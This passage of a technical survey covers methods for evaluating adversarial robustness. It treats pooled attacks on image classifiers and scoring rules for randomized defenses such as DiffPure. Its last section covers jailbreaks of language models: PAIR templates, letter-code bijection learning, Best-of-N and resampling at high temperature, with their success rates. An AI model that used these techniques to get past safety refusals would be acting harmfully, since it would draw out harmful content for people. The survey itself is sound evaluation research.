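Here vₚ is the step of fixed size, measured by p, that most increases the loss to first order, and Πₚ is the PGD projection, using the limit for p. The l-infinity step is the usual PGD step, the l2 step follows the gradient, and the l1 step mainly changes the values with the largest gradients. MSD keeps the candidate with the highest loss and starts the next step from there. The search can therefore move between the regions these limits allow, but it always ends inside at least one of them.

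Maini and colleagues used MSD to generate training images, then evaluated the network with a broad set of separate attacks. They pooled the results for each image, using the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and ten restarts for most attacks:

| Training | l-infinity (0.03) | l2 (0.5) | l1 (12) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Max | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
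| Avg | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Later results did not show MSD's lead over max training. Jiang and Singh reproduce results from a 2022 paper by Croce and Hein for the same kind of network, with the l-infinity limit at 8/255. Pooled accuracy was 44.0% for max training, 43.9% for MSD and 40.1% for avg. Maini and colleagues' max-trained network had probably trained badly, which would fit their finding on MNIST that max training is very sensitive to its settings.

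### Attackers who mix types

Pooling assumes that the attacker uses one type of perturbation per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who splits the budget between types, for example by combining half the permitted rotation and shift with half the l-infinity limit. This attacker can still spend the whole budget on one type, so true accuracy against them can't exceed true accuracy against an attacker limited to one type per image.

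Mixing l-infinity changes with rotations and shifts lowered the max-trained network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. For l-infinity and l1, Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing doesn't help the attacker against a linear classifier. They describe their CIFAR-10 result as consistent with this, although accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0%, a larger drop than pooling the two types had caused. If the threat model allows combined changes, the evaluator has to attack with combinations, because pooling separate attacks can miss inputs that only a combination breaks.

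### Worst attack or worst input

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on a much wider range of changes. It uses nine types: l1, l2 and l-infinity changes, two kinds of change to the JPEG encoding, color shifts, two kinds of spatial distortion, and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. Each type has 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks.

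The benchmark doesn't report plain accuracy. For each attack P, it divides the model's accuracy by that of a reference network trained against exactly that attack:

score(P) = 100 × acc(P) / acc*(P)

A model that keeps 30% accuracy under an attack where the reference network keeps 60% scores 50 for that attack. The benchmark's average score is the mean of these scores over all attacks, and its worst-case score is the minimum. Because the minimum is taken over attacks rather than for each input, the worst-case score corresponds to accuracy under the best single attack, adjusted for difficulty.

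The highest average score is 67.76, and the highest worst-case score is 3.30. The three models with the highest worst-case scores rank only fourth, fifth and sixth by average score. For networks trained with the visual-similarity measure, extra training data raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same, and longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score.

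Dai and colleagues prefer their ratio to pooled accuracy because a single attack that no model can resist would lower every model's pooled accuracy. The ratio corrects for this but doesn't show which inputs each attack broke. It still sets an upper limit on pooled accuracy. Since acc*(P) is at most 100%, a model with a worst-case score of 3.30 has at most 3.3% accuracy under some attack, and pooling all the attacks can't raise that. Every model on the benchmark would therefore have a pooled accuracy of 3.3% or less, well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

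This result doesn't refute the defenses' own claims, because none of the 16 models had trained on every type of perturbation, and the strongest l-infinity attacks use perturbations of up to about 0.1, three times the usual limit. According to Dai and colleagues, spatial attacks generally determine the worst-case score.

With many types of perturbation, pooled accuracy can be far below accuracy under the single most damaging type. Jiang and Singh tested one of their networks on six types that it had not trained on. Its accuracy averaged 50.9% across the types and was 40.2% under the most damaging one, but its pooled accuracy was 26.1%. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports a larger gap over 12 types. A model trained only on l-infinity attacks averaged 61.67% and had at least 30.75% accuracy under each type, but its pooled accuracy was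 13.2%. These gaps of 14 and 18 points are far larger than the usual drop in accuracy from pooling AutoAttack's four attacks, which all search the same region.

### The best figures so far

For CIFAR-10 at the usual three limits, the highest published pooled accuracy appears to be the 53.3% that Jiang and Singh reported in 2024. Their large network, pretrained with extra data, has an accuracy of 54.7% under l-infinity, 74.6% under l2 and 57.9% under l1. On the smaller network used to compare MSD with max training, their method reaches 44.6%, which is 0.6 points above max training and within the variation between runs. Much of the apparent progress since 2019 may therefore come from larger networks and more data. On ImageNet, with limits of 4/255, 2 and 255 for l-infinity, l2 and l1, their best pooled accuracy is 29.1%.

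*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports newer results for a model that sends each input to specialized sub-networks. On CIFAR-100, its pooled accuracy over the same three types is 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it is 39.65%, compared with 37.52%. Routing that depends on the input can mask gradients, so these gains of about two points are less certain than similar gains from ordinary adversarial training.

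Readers also have to check what a paper means by "union". *Generalist++* (2025) uses the word for the average of l-infinity and l2 accuracy. By that definition, Jiang and Singh's best CIFAR-10 network would score about 65%, although it can classify at most 54.7% of images correctly under both types of attack.

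## Pooling attacks on defenses that behave randomly

Pooling assumes that each entry in the success table is fixed, meaning that an attack either found a change to the input that causes an error or didn't. This holds for a deterministic model, which gives the same output every time it runs on the altered input. A stochastic defense can give a wrong output on one run and a correct output on the next, even though the altered input is the same.

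DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a much-studied example. It adds random noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network that turns noisy images into clean ones), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should mask the attacker's small changes. Because the noise differs on every run, an altered image may fool the classifier on three runs out of ten, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count that input as broken.

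### Three meanings of "broken"

Let p be the probability, over the model's own randomness, that it correctly labels an altered input. Evaluators have used p to define three different targets.

Expected accuracy is the mean of p over the test inputs. It applies when the attacker gets one attempt per input and can't predict the random draw, such as when someone uploads a single image to a filter.

If the draws are independent, the model answers correctly N times in a row with probability pᴺ, so survival over N tries is the mean of pᴺ. This target fits an attacker who can send the same input repeatedly and needs only one success, for example to log in to someone else's account. It also fits N people who each send the input once.

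Majority accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model chooses the correct label by classifying many randomized copies of the input and taking a vote. It suits a defense that actually votes before it answers. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2021) used a similar measure in *Stochastic Security*, averaging the classifier's scores over many runs and taking the class with the highest average as the defense's decision. With enough copies, the model becomes almost deterministic, so ordinary pooling works again.

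Two invented models show how far apart the targets can be:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior under attack | Always right on 90% of inputs, always wrong on the rest | Right 90% of the time on every input |
| Expected accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Survival over 10 tries | 90% | 35% |
| Majority accuracy with many copies | 90% | 100% |

An attacker with ten tries would rather face Y, and a defender who can afford to vote would rather own it.

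For each input, the altered version with the lowest p is the attacker's best choice whether they have one try or many, because pᴺ is lowest when p is lowest. Evaluators can therefore still pool attacks by choosing the worst one for each input, as long as they compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. Majority accuracy is a partial exception, because an attack succeeds only if a single wrong label gets more votes than the correct one. If p is 40% and the remaining votes split evenly among nine other classes, the correct label still wins.

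### What repeated attempts do

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied an attacker who sends the same input again and again until the model gets it wrong. They compared a randomized model with a copy that draws its noise once and then reuses it forever. Let q be 1 if the fixed copy labels an input correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The fixed noise comes from the same distribution, so on average over inputs and over possible fixed draws, q equals p. Since p is at most 1, pᴺ is at most p, and

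mean of pᴺ ≤ mean of p = mean of q

The randomized model does strictly worse over several tries whenever some inputs have a p between 0 and 1. Lucas and colleagues state the inequality as pᴺ ≤ q without limiting it to averages, but it can fail for a single input. If p is 0.9 and the fixed noise is a bad draw, q is 0, while the randomized model still has a 35% chance of surviving ten tries.

They measured the effect on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies and shuffled them into groups of n. Each group's most common label served as one prediction, so the share of correct groups estimated p for that image. The randomized version was less robust than the fixed one at every group size they tried, including the 100 copies the defense's inventors used.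 The attacker in this test doesn't optimize anything and needs only the predicted label.

Fixing the noise makes a white-box attack easier because the target stays the same. When Lucas and colleagues attacked DiffPure, its accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and 88% with full randomness. Alternating among three patterns was enough to match full randomness. The researchers concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising, not randomness.

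Later results make this conclusion doubtful. Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code, which only approximates the gradient. Attacks with exact gradients leave the randomized version far below 88%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the group behind AutoAE) ran a similar comparison with exact gradients on a related purifier in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. Its accuracy was 47.27% when the attacker didn't know the noise and 16.80% when the attacker knew all of it. By this measure, the purifier keeps about a third of its robustness without the randomness, compared with three quarters in the earlier test.

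### Averaging gradients over the randomness

A gradient attack that follows a single run adapts its change to noise that the model will not draw again. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, targets the average behavior instead. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). Writing r for the model's random draw, the attacker tries to raise the expected loss

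E[ L(f(x′; r), y) ]

At each step, the attack takes m independent draws r₁, …, rₘ and moves along the average gradient:

(1/m) Σⱼ ∇L(f(x′; rⱼ), y)

Suppose, for example, that the gradient for one color value is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and a single run gives the correct sign 60% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 87%, and averaging 100 runs raises it to 99%. Averaging m runs makes each step take m times as much computation.

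Liu and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD as 69.04% with one draw per step and 55.96% with ten. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) repeatedly estimated the averaged gradient for one image and measured how much the estimates varied. The variation kept shrinking until about 64 draws, whereas most earlier evaluations had used 10 to 20.

EOT improves the search for an effective altered input, but evaluators must still decide how to judge the inputs it finds, and they have often done this incorrectly for stochastic defenses.

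### Lucky failures during the search

Attacks usually test the altered input at every step and stop as soon as the model misclassifies it. This is safe on a deterministic model, but on a stochastic defense it can make the measured accuracy too low or too high.

Pooled accuracy comes out too low if the evaluator counts an input as broken whenever the model fails once during the search. Suppose the model answers an input correctly 90% of the time, and the evaluator runs 20 attacks that have no effect. If each attack tests the model once, the chance that the model passes all 20 tests is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the evaluator would record the input as broken about 88% of the time. Each extra attack lowers the pooled accuracy by giving the model another chance to fail. For the same reason, an attack that tests its progress 900 times will look stronger than one that tests it 100 times.

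The measured accuracy is too high if the evaluator stops at the first failure, saves that altered input, and later tests it on a fresh draw. In the example, the saved version is as harmless as the original, so the model labels it correctly 90% of the time. Had the attack continued, it might have found a version that the model labels correctly only 20% of the time. A cascade of attacks makes this worse, because an input that a weak attack broke by luck never reaches the stronger ones. The pooled result then depends on the order of the attacks, unlike with a deterministic model.

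Pooled accuracy is also no longer a reliable upper bound, because it counts the defense's chance errors as successful attacks and can fall below the true expected accuracy.

### Both errors on one defense

The results in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) show both errors on a single model. The defense applies a random sequence of image changes, such as blurring, rotation, added noise and color shifts, to several copies of the input and averages the class probabilities over the copies. The researchers tuned the strength of each change to make the defense as robust as they could. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an l-infinity limit of 16/255.

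They scored most attacks by saving the altered images and averaging the model's accuracy on them over ten fresh runs. For AutoAttack, they also reported the accuracy when an input counts as broken if the model misclassifies it even once during the attack. They ran AutoAttack's standard version with EOT added, using ten draws, and its "random" mode for stochastic defenses. The random mode uses only two APGD attacks, one on cross-entropy and one on the DLR loss, with 20 draws per step.

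| Attack | Accuracy on saved images, fresh runs | Accuracy if any failure counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | not reported |
| AutoAttack, random mode | 88.62% | 83.83% |
| AutoAttack, standard with EOT | 85.46% | 77.34% |
| PGD with ordinary EOT | 70.79% | not reported |
| Purpose-built attack | 6.34% | not reported |

If any failure counts, the random mode appears to lower accuracy by about 5 points. On fresh runs, accuracy is within 0.5 points of its value with no attack, which is less than the measurement uncertainty, so nearly all of the random mode's recorded successes were luck. The standard version appears to lower accuracy by about 12 points, but lowers it by only 3.6 on fresh runs.

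Sitawarin and colleagues attribute much of AutoAttack's weakness to early stopping. An attack on a stochastic defense should look for the altered image with the highest expected loss, but AutoAttack usually stops at the first image that the model gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack with EOT left the model with 61.13% accuracy on saved images, while plain PGD with EOT left it with 33.83%.

Even when every failure that happened by chance is counted, the defense's accuracy is 77.34%, which is 71 points higher than under the purpose-built attack. For this defense, the scoring rule matters much less than the strength of the attack.

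The purpose-built attack is stronger because its gradients are less noisy. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for every run and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the model's raw scores over the runs, then used the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score as the loss. They also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, which agreed better between runs. To reduce the influence of any one noisy gradient, they combined several momentum terms, each of which carries over part of the earlier steps' direction. The new loss and gradient weighting without momentum left 51% accuracy, and the momentum method without the new loss left 23%, so the attack needed both momentum and the new loss.

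Tramèr and colleagues similarly advise stabilizing the gradients of randomized defenses instead of pooling many runs that all fail. Their averaged-gradient attack on the k-Winners-Take-All defense applied the same idea to a deterministic model. Pooling can't replace this step because, if every run follows a gradient that is mostly noise, adding runs mainly gives the model more chances to fail by accident.

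### The flaw in AutoAttack's random mode

Nie and colleagues had already noticed that DiffPure sometimes kept higher accuracy under AutoAttack's random mode than under the standard version. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the code that selects the final altered image. This code accepts an image as adversarial as soon as the model gets it wrong in one evaluation, so it can keep an image that fooled the model by chance and discard one that would fool it more often.

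Their fix tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one on which the model is least accurate. They applied it to DiffPure and to two similar purifiers, DDPM and DDIM, named after the diffusion methods they use. The attacks on CIFAR-10 used the l-infinity limit:

| Purifier | Random mode as published | After the fix | PGD, 20 steps with 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
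| DDPM | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The fix lowers accuracy by 6 to 11 points here, and by 0.6 to 6.5 points for l2 attacks on the same purifiers. The original code overstated the defense's robustness in each case, as one would expect if it kept images that fooled the model once by chance but later failed to.

On DiffPure, the fixed version does no better than a single PGD attack, and on DDPM it took about five times as long. Its 4-point lead on DDIM may mean that its attacks break different images. But Liu and colleagues don't say whether the 20 tests that selected each image also counted toward the final accuracy. If those tests did count, part of the lead could be an artifact.

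### Choosing on some draws and scoring on others

Croce and Hein recognized that the usual pooling rule doesn't suit random models. In their separate results table for randomized defenses, they use, for each test point, the attack that performs best on average over five runs. This is much better than counting any failure, because one unlucky run can't decide the outcome. But it is safe only if the final accuracy comes from runs other than those used to choose the attack.

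Suppose four attacks each alter an input without any effect, so the model is still right 80% of the time on every version. The evaluator runs the model five times on each version and keeps the lowest of the four averages. The expected value of that lowest average is about 61%, well below the true accuracy of 80%. The attack with the lowest average looks best partly because the model happened to make more mistakes in those five runs, and reusing the runs carries that chance error into the result. With 20 runs per version, the lowest average would still be about 71%. The error is smaller for inputs that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, because their averages vary less by chance.

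New runs remove the error. Once the evaluator has chosen a version, fresh draws know nothing of the choice, so the average over them is an unbiased estimate of that version's p. The chosen version may not be the worst one that the threat model permits, so its p can't be lower than the true minimum. In expectation, the pooled result is again an upper bound on robust accuracy. A sound procedure for expected accuracy is:

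```
for each test input x with label y:
    candidates = [x]
    for attack in attacks:
        run the attack to the end, with averaged gradients
        add its final version and its highest-loss version
    remove candidates that exceed the limit eps

    for c in candidates:
        choice[c] = share of 20 draws with model(c) == y
    worst = candidate with the lowest choice[c]

    score[x] = share of 50 new draws with model(worst) == y

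expected accuracy = mean of score over all test inputs
```

The attack never stops early, and every attack runs on every input. Testing takes much less time than attacking because it needs no gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) separates the two stages this way. On one defense, testing a saved image took 27 seconds, while a full evaluation that included the attack took 13 minutes.

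The other two targets need a different last step. For a defense that votes over ten copies, one run of the model means ten copies and a vote, and the evaluator scores the voted answer. For survival over N tries, the evaluator needs at least N new draws. If the model is right on s of m draws, an unbiased estimate of pᴺ is the chance that N draws picked at random from those m are all correct:

C(s, N) / C(m, N)

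where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 45 correct answers in 50 draws and ten tries, this gives 31%. Raising the observed 90% to the tenth power gives 35%, which is too high on average.

Wang, Fu and colleagues prove in *DiffHammer* (2024) that an unbiased estimate of survival over N tries needs at least N draws. The expected value of any estimate from m draws is a polynomial in p of degree at most m, while survival over N tries is pᴺ, which has degree N. An evaluator who tests each image once can therefore estimate expected accuracy without bias, but not survival over ten tries.

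Expected accuracy also doesn't determine survival, because survival depends on how p varies between inputs. At a limit of 4/255, Wang and colleagues found that PGD with EOT left DiffPure with an average accuracy of 69.80%. If every image had that same p, under 3% would survive ten tries. The measured survival was 41.02%, because the model was reliable on many images and unreliable on others. BPDA, an older attack that skips the purifier when it computes gradients, left a higher average accuracy of 76.27% but almost the same survival, 40.82%, so PGD with EOT had no advantage over it when the attacker had ten tries.

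### What recent tests of purification measure

DiffPure and similar defenses are hard to evaluate because of their memory use as well as their randomness. Purifying one image can take 100 or more denoising steps, and a graphics card runs out of memory storing everything needed for an exact gradient through all of them. Early evaluations approximated the gradient. Newer ones use checkpointing, which stores only the intermediate images and recomputes the rest when the attack needs it. *ADBM* (2024) combines checkpointing with many EOT draws and many attack steps, and argues that this much computation is needed to avoid a false sense of security.

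Published accuracies for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8/255, now cover a wide range:

| Evaluation | What counts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One purification | 70.64% |
| Liu and colleagues, fixed AutoAttack | Candidate chosen by 20 tests | 56.25% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One purification | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | One purification | 45.69% |
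| Du and colleagues | Average over 50 purifications | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of 10 purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any failure among 10 purifications | 17.19% |

The test images, classifiers and attacks differ between rows, so the table isn't a controlled comparison. But the last two rows, both from Kassis and colleagues, use the same kind of attack on the same defense, and the scoring rule alone accounts for 22 points.

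Du and colleagues argue that counting the first failure during an attack overstates the attack's success. *DiffAttack* (2023) had reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues ran the same attack on their own 510 images, saved the altered versions and purified them again. Accuracy was 55.49% with one purification per image and 61.57% when averaging over 50. They present the whole difference from the published figure as evidence of overstatement, but averaging over 50 purifications also changes the measure from expected accuracy to something close to majority-vote accuracy. The fairer comparison is with 55.49%, which leaves a gap of about 9 points, and the different test images may explain some of that.

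Averaging over more purifications can raise or lower measured accuracy, because it moves the prediction for each image toward the answer that image already gets most often. Under BPDA, which is weak against DiffPure, going from one purification to 50 raised accuracy from 80.39% to 86.08%. Under the exact-gradient PGD attack of Du and colleagues, the same change lowered accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76%. Averaging also made the measurements more stable. In three repeats on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

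Kassis and colleagues call the single-purification test statistically invalid, which is too strong if the goal is to measure expected accuracy. One fresh draw per image gives a noisy result for each image, but the average over the test set is unbiased, and a larger test set reduces the noise. Their objection is sound if the attacker can resubmit, because a single test gives little information about how many images would survive several tries.

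Their alternative follows Wang and colleagues in counting an image as broken if any of ten purifications fails. Wang and colleagues justify this with the example of a login system that blocks the attacker after a limited number of attempts. Some of the resulting drop in accuracy is not caused by attacks. On unaltered images, they found that DiffPure was right 90.98% of the time on average, but only 76.56% of the images were classified correctly after all ten purifications. Evaluators who use this measure under attack should therefore also report it for unaltered images, or readers will attribute to the attack failures that happen without it.

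The figure of 17.19% is also based on up to 1,000 tests per image rather than ten, because Kassis and colleagues test ten purifications at every step of an attack that runs for up to 100 steps and stops at the first success. If the model labels a harmless image correctly 99.9% of the time, the image has a 99% chance of passing ten tests but only a 37% chance of passing 1,000. The result applies to an attacker who sends every intermediate version to the real system. A white-box attacker who searches on a private copy and then gets ten login attempts would succeed less often. To measure that attacker's success, the evaluator would have to save one version of each image and test it on ten new draws.

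Wang and colleagues' algorithm reports the lowest robustness over all attack steps, which again favors steps where the random purifications happened to work badly. They argue that testing inside the attack loop leaks no information because each step uses new purifications, but this is true only of each step alone.

Majority voting is much less exposed to this problem. An image that the model labels correctly 90% of the time has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of failing on at least six of ten purifications, so even 100 rounds of testing would rarely break it by chance. The 39.45% for majority voting is therefore better evidence of real weakness than the 17.19%.

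Differences in scoring can also make one attack look better than another. Kassis and colleagues report reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 30.86%, which is 25.39 points below the 56.25% reported by Liu and colleagues. They count an image as broken if any of 20 purifications fails, and they describe the earlier protocol the same way. But Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that they use the 20 tests to pick the candidate with the lowest accuracy. An image that is classified correctly 90% of the time would count as robust only 12% of the time under the first rule, but would pass a single fresh test 90% of the time. The scoring rule probably explains some of the 25-point difference, although the single-purification results suggest that the newer gradients are also better.

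The same mixture of causes affects the debate over how to attack these defenses. Wang and colleagues argue that EOT works poorly on purifiers because different noise draws have different weaknesses, so their gradients partly cancel. Their attack, DiffHammer, gives more weight to draws that seem to share a weakness. Kassis and colleagues corrected errors in DiffHammer's gradient code and compared it with an ordinary full-gradient attack under majority voting. On DiffPure, DiffHammer left 38.28% of images unbroken and the ordinary attack left 39.45%, a difference of three images out of 256. On GDMP, another purifier, DiffHammer left 25.39% and the ordinary attack 16.8%. With correct gradients, the weighting therefore brought no clear benefit on DiffPure and made the attack weaker on GDMP.

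MimicDiffusion shows how much a robustness result can depend on correct gradients. This defense generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a second time, which standard software doesn't do by default. The original evaluation left out this second step and reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradient and used 128 purifications per image. Accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote and to 2.73% when a single failure counted as a break. The lower figure again reflects both the attack's strength and the number of chances to fail, but none of the scoring rules listed here would bring accuracy near the original 92.67%.

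## Pooling jailbreak attacks on language models

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that makes a language model answer a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers can record jailbreak results in the same kind of success table they use for image classifiers. Each row is a harmful request from a test set, each column is an attack or one setting of an attack, and an entry is 1 if the attack got a harmful answer to that request. A request counts as broken if any entry in its row is 1.

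The table's entries are less reliable for language models than for image classifiers. Anyone can check whether an altered image changes the predicted label, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment. Evaluators usually use a classifier or another language model as the judge. If the judge wrongly labels an answer harmful, the table gets a false 1, which pooling never removes. Most language models' output is also partly random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.

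Jailbreaks have no direct counterpart to the limit ε, because an attacker can usually reword a request in any way. The threat model instead limits what the attacker can see and how many queries or conversation turns they get. The table also needs a column for the unaltered request, because some models answer some harmful requests without any attack, and those answers should not count as attack successes.

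### Two measures for an attack with many settings

Most jailbreak attacks have settings that the evaluator must choose, and papers often publish success rates for only one or a few of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two further figures. Union Coverage (UC), the share of requests that at least one tested setting breaks, is ordinary union coverage with the settings of one attack as the ensemble. 1 − UC therefore corresponds to pooled accuracy. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the average one:

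VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

It is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works.

Maple and colleagues tested two attacks on 100 of the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, sampled to keep the proportions of its seven harm categories. They used HarmBench's own classifier to judge whether each attack succeeded.

In PAIR, one of the two attacks, a second language model writes the prompt and revises it after seeing the target's reply. Maple and colleagues used three instruction templates for this second model and allowed one, two or three rounds, giving nine settings. The targets were two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B. The last column below shows the coverage that the templates' three separate success rates would produce if the templates succeeded independently. For one round on Mistral-7B, this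 is 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 48.9%.

| Model and rounds | Role-play | Logical appeal | Authority | Any of the three | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 1 | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 | 42% | 31% | 47% | 75% | 78.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 | 53% | 55% | 69% | 88% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1 | 28% | 31% | 35% | 66% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2 | 53% | 56% | 61% | 88% | 91.9% |
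| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 | 61% | 64% | 75% | 93% | 96.5% |

Pooling the templates raises the success rate 18 to 31 points above that of the best single template. This increase is 78% to 96% of what pooling would add if the templates succeeded independently. AutoAttack's attacks on the network of Mądry and colleagues break nearly nested sets of inputs, and pooling them gave less than 1% of the increase expected from independent attacks.

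Maple and colleagues also report coverage of 88% and 93% for PAIR over all its settings, so the shorter runs seem to add nothing to the three-round ones. The researchers suggest that different depths can break different requests, but these totals don't show that.

The other attack, bijection learning, uses examples to teach the target a letter code and then makes the request in that code. Maple and colleagues tried six values each for the number of letters the code leaves unchanged and the number of examples in the prompt, which gave 36 settings and 3,600 answers per model.

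| Model | Best setting | Mean of 36 settings | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The 17% figure for Llama-3.1-8B leaves out more than half of the requests that the judge counted as broken. On Mistral-7B, the best setting fails to break 19 requests, but each of them is broken by at least one other setting.

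The VSM is harder to interpret because it depends on which settings the evaluator includes. For Mistral-7B, the VSM of 0.803 means the best setting does about five times as well as the average one. If the evaluator had tested only the six settings that leave all 26 letters unchanged, the mean would have been 65.7% and the VSM 0.19. For PAIR on the same model, the VSM is 0.425 over all nine settings but 0.14 over the three-round ones. Useless settings don't change Union Coverage, but an evaluator can raise the VSM by adding settings that rarely work, just as weak attacks could inflate DEEPSEC's average over attacks.

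Six settings use a code that leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so their prompts contain the request in plain text and differ only in the number of examples. Yet these are the strongest settings on all three models. On Qwen3-0.6B, each breaks between 33% and 52% of the requests, and together they break 83%. Nearly all of the gain from pooling on this model therefore comes from prompts that are almost the same.

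### Different attacks or just more attempts

Maple and colleagues conclude that the settings are complementary, meaning they succeed on different requests. But repeated attempts with a single setting can produce the same gap if the outcomes are partly random.

On Mistral-7B, PAIR's best one-round template broke 24% of the requests, and the three templates together broke 48%. Three runs of the best template alone would break 1 − 0.76³, or 56%, if each run had an independent 24% chance of breaking each request, but only 24% if the outcome for each request were fixed. Without knowing how random the outcomes are, one can say only that the figure lies between these two. With three rounds, the range is 69% to 97%, and the templates together broke 88%. For bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B, 36 runs of the best setting could break anywhere from 17% to almost 100%, and the 36 different settings together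 broke 43%.

Maple and colleagues report no control that pools repeated runs of the best setting, with as many runs as there are settings. They also don't give the models' temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), the model always takes the most likely next word, so repeating a prompt doesn't help the attacker. They limited PAIR to one search at a time to separate the effect of the templates from that of repeated sampling, but an attacker who tries three templates still gets three chances to succeed by luck.

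If the judge is right, Union Coverage is a fair estimate of what an attacker achieves with one attempt at every setting, whether each success came from a well-suited template or from luck. The control matters for explaining the gain and for choosing a defense. Blocking one setting protects some requests if the settings are complementary, but if the gain comes from chance, the attacker can repeat any remaining setting.

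Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran this kind of control on an older attack, Generation Exploitation, which changes only how a model samples its answer, using 49 combinations of temperature and similar settings. Its inventors reported that it broke 89% of requests on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, a gradient-based attack. But they sampled 392 answers per request for their own attack and only one for GCG. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers.

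Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 answers to each of 100 requests at each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% at almost all settings, but as temperature rose, many more requests were broken at least once in 49 answers at the same setting. This happened because a higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from about zero to slightly above zero. On these models, most of the apparent advantage of trying different sampling settings came from sampling more answers.

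Repeating the plain request can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each of 160 requests 50 times, unaltered and at a high temperature, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. In an earlier benchmark with the same requests and model, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% after about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The comparison is only approximate because the two tests used different judges. The 83% also overstates how often the model did something harmful because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, some of the requests are innocuous, such as one about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

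Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect with 50 more clearly harmful requests. When they asked Llama 2 7B each request once without a jailbreak, none of their three judges recorded a success. After 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used, their strictest judge counted 50% of the requests as broken. One of the researchers checked informally and got about 42%. The team recommends comparing every attack with the unaltered request, using the same generation settings and number of answers. For the 36 settings of bijection learning, this would mean asking each plain request 36 times.

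### How coverage grows with the number of attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* describes an attack that repeats a request many times with small random changes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fits its success rate after N attempts, ASR, with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants for each model. Its authors use the curve to forecast success from a tenth of the samples. To take an invented example with b = 0.3, a success rate of 50% after 100 attempts would become 71% after 1,000 and 84% after 10,000.

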